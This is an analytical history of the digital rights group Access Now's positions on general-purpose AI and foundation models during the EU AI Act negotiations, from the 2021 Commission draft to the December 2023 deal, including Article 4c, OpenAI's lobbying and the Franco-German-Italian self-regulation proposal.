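# Access Now on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

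## Access Now, the AI Act and the problem of general-purpose AI

Access Now is an international digital rights organisation with a policy team in Brussels. It gives technical help to people at risk online, funds smaller groups, organises the RightsCon conference and lobbies governments. Its Brussels staff have worked on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, since 2021. The European Commission proposed the law in April that year, and it entered into force in August 2024.

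One long dispute over the AI Act concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT, are the best-known example. The law could make the developer responsible for harm such a model causes, or the businesses and public bodies that put it to a particular use, or both. Access Now came to the question with a general theory of how AI law should work, and GPAI was low on its list of priorities.

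Fanny Hidvégi, Daniel Leufer and Caterina Rodelli spoke for Access Now on the Act. Hidvégi ran its European policy work until she moved to a philanthropic initiative in 2024. She also sat on the High-Level Expert Group that advised the Commission on AI strategy, as Access Now (2021) noted in its August submission to the Commission's consultation on the draft. Leufer, a policy analyst with a doctorate in philosophy, was the contact for that submission. Rodelli was an EU policy analyst. Access Now also belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and it made many of its demands jointly with EDRi and others. Those joint texts show what Access Now was willing to endorse, but they are weaker evidence of what it would have written alone.

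### How the 2021 draft worked

The Commission modelled the draft on EU product-safety law, which requires a maker to show that a product is safe for its intended use before selling it. The draft divided AI systems into four levels. Article 5 banned a handful of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Annex III listed high-risk uses under eight headings, including education, employment, policing and border control, and most of the law's requirements applied to these uses. Article 52 covered chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, and mainly required that people be told they were dealing with a machine or a synthetic image. All other systems had no new duties. The Commission put spam filters, AI-enabled video games and "the vast majority of AI systems" in that last group, in an announcement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted.

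Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and places it on the market. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the law's requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work (called the "user" in the draft), had much lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, keep the logs, and, if something went seriously wrong, stop using the system and report the problem.

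A system's risk level depended largely on its intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news outlet, gives the Act's definition as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" and traces the idea to product-safety law. Software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk because it is intended for hiring, which is on the list of high-risk uses. A firm that trains a large language model and sells access to it has no such specific use in mind. One customer might use the model to write advertisements and another to sort job applications.

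Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that such AI is hard to place in any of the four categories because by definition it has no specific purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, likewise criticised the draft's heavy reliance on intended purpose, and compared the exercise to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Under the draft's logic, a company that built a hiring tool on somebody else's language model would become the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to vouch for a model it had not trained and whose training data it had probably never seen.

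Governments noticed the gap within months. Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among member states in the Council, circulated a compromise text on 29 November 2021 with a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the reasoning that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" under the law. The text therefore favoured developers by leaving these systems outside the law unless somebody combined them with a high-risk application.

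### Rights or risks

Access Now had objected to the AI Act's risk-based design before the draft existed. In February 2021, in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) attacked the plan in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, under which a system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use carried significant risks. Estelle Massé led Access Now's data protection work.

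Access Now objected mainly to letting companies assess the risks of their own AI systems. Risk assessment suits a company judging its own operational risks, but Access Now argued that applying it to AI would have companies weigh their own interests against other people's fundamental rights, with an obvious motive to play the risks down. In its view, rights should not be weighed this way at all. It also warned that a dangerous system wrongly classified as low-risk would escape scrutiny. It considered some uses, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), incompatible with human rights whatever safeguards a company added, and wanted the law to ban them outright.

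Access Now wanted a human rights impact assessment for every AI application in every field, public or private, instead of a system of risk levels. Anyone who wanted to develop or deploy a system would have to show that it did not violate rights. Risks could be assessed afterwards to decide how to act on the result. The model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. The GDPR mentions risk, for example in its rules on data breaches, but the rights it gives people apply at any level of risk.

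The Commission answered that the rules should be proportionate to the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems create, a principle that remains in a recital of the Act. If most AI systems are like spam filters, an impact assessment for each one would be expensive and offer very little protection. Hidvegi and her co-authors did not estimate that cost, but they partly answered the objection by arguing that systems people think trivial can do real damage. Their example was automated gender recognition, which systematically misclassifies trans people. This is a good argument for assessing gender recognition systems, but a poor one for assessing spam filters.

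The criticism that companies would assess themselves is only partly true of the 2021 draft. Legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses, so a company could not declare its hiring software harmless. But the draft left the conformity assessment to providers, so the concern about their motives still applied.

Scholars have also questioned the appeal to the GDPR. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) rejects the common view that rights drive EU technology law, and argues that even the GDPR works as risk management. On Access Now's side, *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta, 2024) restates the contrast with the GDPR.

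In practice, Access Now worked within the risk-based draft once it was published. *EU takes minimal steps to regulate harmful AI systems*, its reaction on the day of the proposal, welcomed the principle of bans and the planned public database of high-risk systems, but complained that the bans had too many loopholes and that the enforcement rules were unclear. By August, Access Now was calling the proposal a "workable framework" that needed significant changes.

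Under the rights-first theory, the developer of a general-purpose model could not have escaped assessment by naming no use, because the duty covered every application, whether or not it was on a list of uses. But an impact assessment has to examine a particular setting and the people affected, and Access Now insisted in its August submission that a provider cannot foresee every risk in the abstract. It therefore proposed that every deployer of a high-risk system carry out a data protection impact assessment or, where privacy law did not require one, a human rights impact assessment. It also welcomed the duties on providers and thought they could be stronger, but its detailed proposals were for deployers. An employer's impact assessment may well catch a discriminatory hiring tool, but it gives the developer of the underlying model no reason to test or document anything.

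The submission mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, once, citing an experiment in a medical setting in which a chatbot running on the model suggested that a fictional patient commit suicide. Access Now used the case to show that telling people they are talking to a machine does not remove the danger. The submission does not go on to discuss what obligations OpenAI had before it let others build on the model.

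### The November 2021 statement and the amendment papers

On 30 November 2021 Access Now and more than 110 other organisations published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which Access Now had helped to draft. By May 2022 it had 123 signatories. The signatories set nine goals for the law. They wanted risk categories that legislators could update, wider bans, impact assessments by deployers, public registration of high-risk uses, and a right to an explanation and a remedy. They also wanted accessibility for disabled people, environmental reporting, limits on what private standards bodies could decide, and an end to exemptions such as the one for the EU's large migration databases. Hidvégi said in Access Now's release that the aim was a law that protected people's rights effectively, not just any AI law.

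The statement does not mention GPAI. It came out one day after the Slovenian text, so the omission cannot be read as a response to Article 52a. There is no known 2021 statement by Access Now on that article.

Access Now's priorities are clearer from a different dispute in the same weeks, over the law's definition of AI. Member states wanted to narrow it, and on 23 November Access Now's *EU policy makers* (2021), written jointly with AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, called on them to stop. Public authorities use fairly simple software to run welfare payments and unemployment training, and private firms use it to score people's creditworthiness. A definition confined to machine learning and other advanced techniques would exclude all of these uses. The two groups argued that the law should focus on the effect on people, not the type of technology. Access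 Now feared that the law would miss simple systems, while the GPAI debate was about whether it would cover the most advanced ones.

In May 2022 the coalition turned its goals into legal amendments. Access Now lists fourteen papers and names the groups that led or shared the drafting of each:

| Subject | Papers | Access Now's part |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics and predictive policing | 5 | Led or co-led 4 |
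| Migration and borders | 1 | Co-drafted |
| Updating the risk categories | 1 | Led |
| Transparency to the public and to affected people | 2 | Other groups led |
| Deployers' duties; rights and redress | 2 | Other groups led |
| Accessibility; environmental reporting | 2 | Other groups led |
| Military and national security uses | 1 | Another group led |

None of the fourteen papers is about GPAI. EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* adds a fifteenth, but it is about technical standards. According to its own list, Access Now led or helped to draft six papers, five of which are about surveillance or borders.

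It would be unfair to read too much into GPAI's absence from Access Now's 2022 amendment papers, because ChatGPT did not appear until November that year and police forces were already using facial recognition. But GPAI was already under discussion. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published in the same month as the amendment papers, was devoted to the subject, following the Council's Article 52a and the competing amendments in Parliament. The institute works on large-scale dangers from advanced technology, a concern for which Access Now has shown little patience. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) criticises advocacy groups, "often with the word 'future' in their names", for drawing attention away from present harms towards speculative ones. That criticism is consistent with the omission of GPAI from the amendment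 papers, but it came two years later and cannot prove the reason for it.

This emphasis was still visible in November 2026, when the AI Act section of Access Now's main web page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, highlighted five texts. They covered the law's overall failings, its history, migration, the joint statement and the rights-first essay.

### Would updating the risk categories have reached GPAI?

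The only paper that might have touched on GPAI was the one on "future-proofing" the risk categories, which Access Now led alone. The draft Act let the Commission add new high-risk uses to Annex III, but only under the eight existing headings. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) objected to the same restriction. The draft had no procedure for updating the lists of banned practices and of systems with disclosure duties. Access Now wanted all three lists open to revision as technology changed, and in its 2021 submission it had asked for the Act to allow new headings in Annex III.

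This would have helped with new applications of general-purpose models. If medical chatbots had spread, for example, the Commission could have added a heading for them, and anyone selling one would have had to meet all the high-risk duties. Parliament's draft report of April 2022 proposed letting the Commission change the headings, and it also proposed adding some uses of generative AI to the high-risk list. The coalition welcomed both changes in *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022).

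Even with a longer list of uses, the developer of the model underneath the chatbot would have had no new duty so long as it declared no listed purpose. In theory the Commission could have listed general-purpose models themselves under a new heading, but that would have depended on its willingness to act, and it would have applied rules written for single-purpose products to models with no single purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a more direct approach in *'Globally significant' AI Act must recognise those affected by AI* (2022), which was to judge risk by a system's "reasonably foreseeable" purpose. Under that test, a developer that could foresee employers using its model for hiring would find it much harder to argue that it had never intended that use.

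The coalition addressed GPAI in one paragraph near the end of its reaction to Parliament's report. It welcomed the report's decision not to add a special exemption, and warned that the exemptions in circulation would "let some of the largest AI providers escape regulatory scrutiny". It accepted that such systems might need particular treatment, and asked that any new provisions impose "tailored obligations". The document lists no signatories, so the paragraph is evidence of the coalition's view, not of a position Access Now had developed itself. The paragraph does not specify what the obligations should be, and civil society groups did not devote a letter to GPAI until October 2022.

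## 2022 to mid-2023: the case for duties on model developers

On 20 April 2022 the European Parliament's two lead committees published their draft report on the AI Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, wrote it as rapporteurs, the members who steer a law through Parliament. In its press release that day, *EU Parliament’s draft of AI Act*, Access Now credited them with resisting industry pressure to narrow the definition of AI or create loopholes for GPAI providers. This took up half a sentence in a release mainly about predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The rapporteurs had kept out a new exemption but had not given model developers any duties.

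### The Council's Article 4c

Meanwhile, member states were adding GPAI to the Act. France took over the Council presidency in January 2022, and in May it deleted Slovenia's Article 52a, which had left general-purpose systems outside the Act. Article 4b of the French replacement, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), required general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data governance, technical documentation and accuracy. Developers would check their own compliance and would have to give information to companies that built high-risk products on their systems. Small and medium-sized developers were exempt.

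Article 4c also exempted larger providers from Article 4b if they had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in their instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of significant misuse had to act to prevent more.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called this a loophole through which developers could shed responsibility "using a standard legal disclaimer". Experts led by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made the same objection in a policy brief. Both omit the good-faith condition. A strict regulator could have refused the exemption to nearly every large developer, since they all know that some customers will misuse their models, but a lenient one could have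 accepted almost any disclaimer. The dispute would have been about what a company had reason to believe, and would usually have come after its model was on sale.

The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position in December 2022, under Czech chairmanship. Its final text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended Article 4b to all the requirements in Title III, Chapter 2, the Act's main list for high-risk systems. But those requirements would bind developers only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts, detailed rules that member states vote on in committee. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt these acts, and it could adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible. Article 4c survived with small changes.

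### The letter of 25 October 2022

While the Council was still negotiating, ten organisations wrote to members of the European Parliament asking for ex-ante obligations on GPAI providers, meaning duties they must meet before a product reaches the market. Access Now signed the letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), with EDRi, Panoptykon, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and other rights groups. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, also signed.

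The signatories defined an AI system as general-purpose if it could do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. The Council's definition depended on the functions the provider intended the system to perform, such as translation or speech recognition. A test based on what a system can do leaves a developer less room to avoid the law through how it defines its product. Still, the AI Now brief recommended the Council's definition as a model, so that the law would reach well beyond chatbots.

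The signatories then said that general-purpose systems had already spread extremist content, shown bias against Muslims, revealed personal data and encouraged self-harm. For self-harm, they cited the medical chatbot experiment that Access Now had used in 2021 to show the limits of disclosure rules. They now used it to argue for duties on the model's developer.

The signatories' main argument was that developers controlled the models and downstream businesses did not. Only a handful of companies could build such models, and all of them were rich and employed leading researchers. A single model could underlie several hundred products, and "any failure present in the foundation will be present in the downstream uses". The downstream businesses generally could not change the model, lacked the capacity to examine its data and did not know the reasons for its design. The signatories argued that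 leaving the legal duties to these businesses would make the products less safe.

They therefore asked that developers meet all the requirements in Title III, Chapter 2, regardless of how they released their models. Deployers would keep the duties that depend on a particular use: human oversight, logging, documentation specific to that use, and extra testing for accuracy and robustness. These duties would matter most for novel uses that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen.

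The two halves of this proposal are not quite consistent. Chapter 2 includes human oversight and logging, so a developer that had to meet all of it would have taken on duties that the signatories assigned to deployers. France's May text matched the signatories' reasoning more closely than their own demand did, because it had left those two requirements out of its list for developers.

A business that builds on a model inherits flaws it did not cause and often cannot remove, but the claim that every failure passes downstream is too strong. The business can filter the model's output or adjust its behaviour with further training, and some flaws don't affect a given use. For example, a model's errors about medicine do no harm in a tool that writes advertisements.

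The United States government had argued the opposite in a non-paper, an informal position paper that governments circulate during negotiations. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes its warning that risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may know little about how customers use its system. This is a good objection to making OpenAI assess the risks of one employer's hiring process. It is a much weaker objection to duties to document a model, examine its training data and test it for common biases, since a developer can do these things without knowing who the customers are.

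The letter was the most detailed text on GPAI that Access Now had yet endorsed, but Access Now may not have led the work. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) names the institute as the publisher, and the letter's definition comes from a paper co-written by Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders. Access Now and the institute had different reasons for wanting the same rule. By the summer of 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) was asking legislators to cover systems that could create dangerous chemicals or threaten global security. The harms in the letter, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, already concerned Access Now.

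### Who tests the hiring tool?

Suppose a firm with ten employees builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It pays for access to a large language model, writes instructions for it and sells the result to employers. Because of its training data, the model tends to score applicants with foreign names lower. Who must look for that bias depends on the text of the AI Act.

| Text | Model developer | Small firm | Employer |
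|---|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, 2021 | No duty | Tests the tool and vouches for all of it | Follows instructions, monitors use |
| Council text, if the developer permits high-risk uses | Tests the model once the implementing acts apply | Tests the tool, with information from the developer | Follows instructions, monitors use |
| Council text, if the developer validly excludes them | No duty to test, but must act on misuse it learns of | Tests the tool, with no right to the developer's information | Follows instructions, monitors use |
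| October 2022 letter | Tests the model before release | Tests the tool for hiring | Oversees its use |

The last row departs slightly from the letter. The signatories divided actors into providers and "users (deployers)", and put the firm that builds the tool in the same group as the employer that buys it. Under the Act, the firm would be a provider and the employer a deployer. The letter contains no separate proposal for firms in the middle of the chain.

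A developer that excluded high-risk uses escaped the duties to test and to share information, because both were in Article 4b. Building a high-risk tool on the model would then break the developer's terms, so an honest firm would choose another model. A firm that built the tool anyway would alone have to vouch for the model under the law, while knowing little about it.

Even without seeing the training data, the firm can submit the same CV under different names and check whether the score changes. If it finds bias, it can change its instructions, add a correction or switch suppliers. But it cannot retrain the model, and if several hundred firms build on that model, each must find the same flaw for itself. It makes sense for the developer to test once for biases that will turn up in many products, and for the firm to test for those that appear only in hiring, which is roughly the division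 the signatories wanted.

### OpenAI's white paper and Leufer's answer

A month before the letter, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the Act. TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests, and *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made it public the following June.

OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company said customers reached GPT-3 through its servers instead of downloading it, so it could review who signed up, monitor what they did and stop repeated abuse. It would not support a customer that used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one that used it to draft a job advertisement for a person to review.

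OpenAI believed that these policies already qualified it for the Article 4c exemption. It objected to the good-faith condition because a developer that would lose the exemption by having reasons to expect misuse would do better not to look for it. OpenAI proposed replacing the condition with requirements to assess the possibility of misuse periodically and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

Leufer reviewed the white paper for TIME and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". He pointed out that OpenAI publicly asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety work, yet rejected any proposal to make that work the legal minimum.

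OpenAI had a point about GPT-3, since drafting an advertisement and rejecting an applicant are very different uses of one model, and the Act's risk levels depended on use. But a model's biases come from its training, before any customer uses it, and banning its use for hiring decisions doesn't address the same bias in a permitted product. OpenAI's account of its own monitoring also weakens the American government's argument, since a company that reviews its customers' applications can learn a good deal about how they use its model. Developers that let people download their models have far less control, which is presumably why the signatories wanted the duties to apply to every method of release.

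Leufer's summary was a little unfair, because OpenAI did offer to have two of its practices written into the law and was right that the good-faith condition could reward wilful ignorance. But he was correct on the main point, because under OpenAI's wording, a developer that assessed its own risks and took steps it considered reasonable would have escaped every other duty in Article 4b, including those on data governance and documentation. Access Now had attacked a similar arrangement in 2021, in which companies judge the risks of their own products.

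OpenAI also wanted narrower high-risk categories for hiring and education, so that they would not cover tools for drafting job descriptions or exam questions. Leufer told TIME that an exemption added later "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Council's final text had such an exemption, which removed a system from the high-risk list if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The sequence does not prove that OpenAI caused the change, and Perrigo notes that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to move the burden from model developers to the companies that apply their models.

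### The May 2023 explainer

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Access Now published an explainer, *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights* (2023). It gives a better example of inherited bias than any in the letter. Lensa, an app that turns selfies into avatars, produced sexualised and even nude images of Black, Asian and Latina women without their consent. Access Now traced the problem to the image model that Lensa's makers had used to build the app.

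Access Now's second worry was that AI would entrench the power of the largest technology companies while their opaque systems spread into social services and hiring. Only these companies had the data, computing power and expertise to get the most from these models. The signatories of the October letter had cited the same concentration of resources as a reason why developers could afford to comply.

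Access Now saw a strong case for banning certain applications but did not ask for a ban on generative AI models, observing that there was "no strong call" for one. It mentioned that legislators were considering transparency about training data, hidden labour and environmental impact. It insisted only that companies respect human rights standards and existing law, and did not repeat the letter's demand for the high-risk requirements.

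The explainer also dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity as "sci-fi speculation" that distracted from present harms such as worker surveillance and wrongful accusations of welfare fraud. One of its arguments was that models like GPT-4 only produced plausible responses to prompts, much as a phone completes a text message. When Access Now asked ChatGPT for its most relevant publications on AI, only one of the five results was real.

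Comparing a chatbot to autocomplete was reasonable in May 2023, but the comparison no longer fits AI well. Models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human help. That does not show that AI will destroy humanity, but the comparison is no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility. The arguments about bias and corporate power never depended on the models being weak.

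### Parliament's position and Access Now's reaction

By April 2023 the rapporteurs had dropped general-purpose AI from Parliament's list of high-risk systems, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Parliament instead created a separate category for foundation models, which are large models on which other applications are built. The committees approved the text on 11 May, and the full Parliament did so on 14 June.

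According to Perrigo, developers of foundation models would have to carry out risk assessments, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained them on copyrighted material. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that developers would have to disclose information about training data, environmental impact and the results of in-house audits. The institute supported these rules but wanted an independent body to assess each model before release, because in its view self-assessment had consistently proved less reliable.

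In the hiring example, the developer would have had duties whatever its terms of service said about hiring. Parliament rejected the Article 4c approach but did not adopt the full high-risk requirements sought by the signatories of the October letter. The result was closer to the "tailored obligations" in *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the joint text of May 2022. Sarah Chander of EDRi told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for", referring to Parliament's decision to drop a proposal to treat some generative AI as high-risk. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label and told TIME that it supported the new category, but Parliament also voted for binding duties that OpenAI had not requested in its white paper.

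Leufer called the committee text "overwhelmingly good news" in The Verge's *EU draft legislation will ban AI for mass biometric surveillance*. Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain*, published in May, and *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), published in June, welcomed the same five things, including impact assessments by deployers and bans on biometric surveillance. Both also named the same three priorities for the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Foundation models are in neither list. European Digital Rights' *European Parliament* (2023), a joint statement that Access Now had helped to draft before the votes, made fourteen demands, none of them on GPAI.

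Access Now's June warning that the Act could turn into self-regulation was about Article 6, the rule for classifying systems as high-risk. Parliament had added a step that let providers judge whether their own systems posed a significant risk. A firm selling a hiring tool might then decide that its product was not high-risk, and the high-risk rules would no longer require it to test for bias.

Access Now returned to GPAI in July, when it drafted *EU Trilogues* (2023) with EDRi and eleven other groups. *EU Trilogues* ends its list of demands with "a clear set of obligations" on GPAI providers, so that smaller companies and deployers would not carry duties better suited to the original developers. The groups did not repeat the call for all the high-risk requirements, and Parliament's text already came close to meeting their demand.

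## Late 2023 and early 2024: the self-regulation proposal and the final deal

Spain chaired the Council from July to December 2023 and had to find a text on general-purpose AI that both the Council and Parliament could accept. Only Parliament wanted to write duties for every foundation model into the law itself.

### The Spanish compromise

Spain proposed to sort models into tiers, with extra duties for the most capable. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the plan that negotiators discussed on 24 October. All developers of foundation models would have to document them, run them through standard benchmarks and report the results of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Developers of "very capable" models would also have to allow outside testing. Spain wanted to define these models by the computing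 power used to train them. Further rules would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users.

The tiers dealt with a problem in Parliament's text. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) points out that independent open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use, often lack the resources to meet Parliament's full list of duties. The heaviest rules would have applied to only about ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a Future Society estimate cited in *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory.

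The European AI Forum, which represents European AI companies, wrote its statement with Aleph Alpha, a German model developer, and two smaller firms. They accepted tiers but objected to basing them on compute. They argued that the amount of computation used to train a model does not determine how risky it is, and that technical progress would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. Compute is indeed a crude measure, since a small model that screens job applicants may do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. However, a developer can calculate it before release, when nobody yet knows everything the model can do.

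The companies proposed to sort models by openness instead. A developer that published its model and its risk documentation would have no further duties, while one that kept them secret would face outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. So in late October, Aleph Alpha was still prepared to accept binding duties on model developers.

### The breakdown and the non-paper

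At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked Spain to withdraw its approach to foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have given the whole law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

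Italy sided with France and Germany, and on 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed tiers for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to write a model card, a document explaining how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. They suggested that a card might include the model's size, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests.

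A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting themselves, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

Only the model card was mandatory. The governments left its contents largely to "best practices within the developers community", and a developer whose card revealed serious bias would have had no legal duty to reduce it. They accepted regulation of general-purpose systems, as distinct from the models inside them. OpenAI would therefore have had to follow the Act's rules for ChatGPT, but would have had to provide only a model card for the underlying model that it sold to other companies.

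The governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology, and the Commission's 2021 draft had followed the same reasoning. They also objected to "un-tested norms" and wanted European companies to be able to compete. The complaint about untested rules had some merit, because there was no widely accepted definition of a very capable model. But developers can document a model and its training data without such a definition. Uncertainty about the right thresholds is a reason to let the Commission revise them, but a weak reason to leave out sanctions.

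The best-known European company in the dispute was Mistral AI, a French start-up that raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch in May 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the planned rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, told a meeting of the three countries that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

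Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, attributes the three governments' position to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. That is easy to believe of Mistral, given O's connections, but less obvious for Aleph Alpha, which had endorsed stricter rules than the non-paper's only 25 days earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) instead blames the American companies, and notes that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But figures about access to the Commission are poor evidence of what influenced the French, German and Italian governments, which blocked the talks.

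Digital trade associations from across Europe backed the three governments in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), published on 23 November, and supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. They warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market under the Act. That figure fits poorly with their conclusion, because a small firm that builds on somebody else's model would save money if the model's developer had to do more of the testing and documentation.

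### The replies

"This is a declaration of war," a Parliament official told the news outlet Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Parliament's negotiators responded in their own paper, quoted by Open Future, that self-regulation alone "cannot produce safe AI systems". They wanted basic transparency duties for all general-purpose models, and binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards for those posing systemic risks.

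Open Future, a think tank that works on open-source and digital policy, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. In its reply, Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso argued that even the best-funded companies would avoid the cost of transparency unless the law required it. They compared the situation to social media, which the EU had regulated only after the platforms were dominant. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, said in the organization's *EU* that the three governments were putting the whole law at risk. She called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability.

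Open Future and Amnesty made these criticisms in their own names. No response by Access Now to the non-paper has been found, though one may exist.

### The statement by 60 organisations

Access Now's known statements from the last days of the negotiations are mostly about policing. *EU*, published by the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, reproduces an open letter that Access Now signed with 59 other organisations and 26 individual experts. The copy is undated, but the signatories describe the supposedly final negotiation as dragging on, which places the letter between 6 and 8 December 2023.

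The signatories wrote about predictive policing, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and mass biometric surveillance. They also opposed a blanket exemption for national security, the export of banned systems, and transparency exemptions for police and migration authorities. "No AI Act deal can be worth legitimising digital tools of oppression," they wrote. They did not mention foundation models or general-purpose AI.

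The signatories did not mention models, but they were not indifferent to them. Amnesty and Keller both signed the letter, and Keller had published his attack on self-regulation the week before. The coalition apparently chose to focus on police AI in the last days of the talks. Leufer did the same. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) reports that when the Council pressed Parliament to accept a package on the bans, he called the text "an absolute disgrace" and said that no deal could rest on it.

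### Did the dispute over models weaken the bans?

Negotiators handled the rules for models and the bans together. In October, Spain named them as the two topics on which it wanted political guidance, and both were on the agenda for 6 December. Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in mid-November that models, biometric surveillance and governance were "interlinked" and had to be solved in parallel. France opposed binding rules for models and also led the demand for a broad national security exemption. Parliament could plausibly have made concessions on surveillance to save the rules for models.

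But most of the evidence suggests that the bans would have shrunk anyway. Member states were already demanding more exceptions for biometric surveillance before the talks broke down. On 24 November the Council of the EU circulated a note in which Spain acknowledged the member states' "very limited flexibilities". Spain proposed accepting bans on scraping facial images and on emotion recognition at work and in education, along with narrow bans on biometric categorisation and individual predictive policing. The final list was much the same. Negotiators had also agreed in principle by late October on the filter that lets providers declare a listed system not to be high-risk, so the November crisis cannot be why Access Now lost that argument.

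The timing of the last session also suggests this. By early on 7 December, after 22 hours of talks, negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models. They still disagreed strongly about law enforcement and did not finish until late on 8 December.

The dispute did take up attention. In AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal*, the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that after so much publicity, politicians might present the rules for models as a compromise when they were "clearly rather minimal". In a February 2024 interview for *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an episode of the technology ethics podcast The Good Robot, Leufer and Rodelli blamed the Act's weaknesses on industry lobbying, governments and political bargaining. Neither suggested that the fight over models was why they lost the bans.

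### The December deal

The final rules for models are based on a draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 28 November. Spain had by then replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", and the draft's provisional Articles C, D and E became Articles 53, 55 and 56 of the Act.

Article 53 requires providers of all GPAI models to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation and information duties, but not from the other two.

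Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and test them against attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is stricter than the one in Spain's November draft, which was ten times higher.

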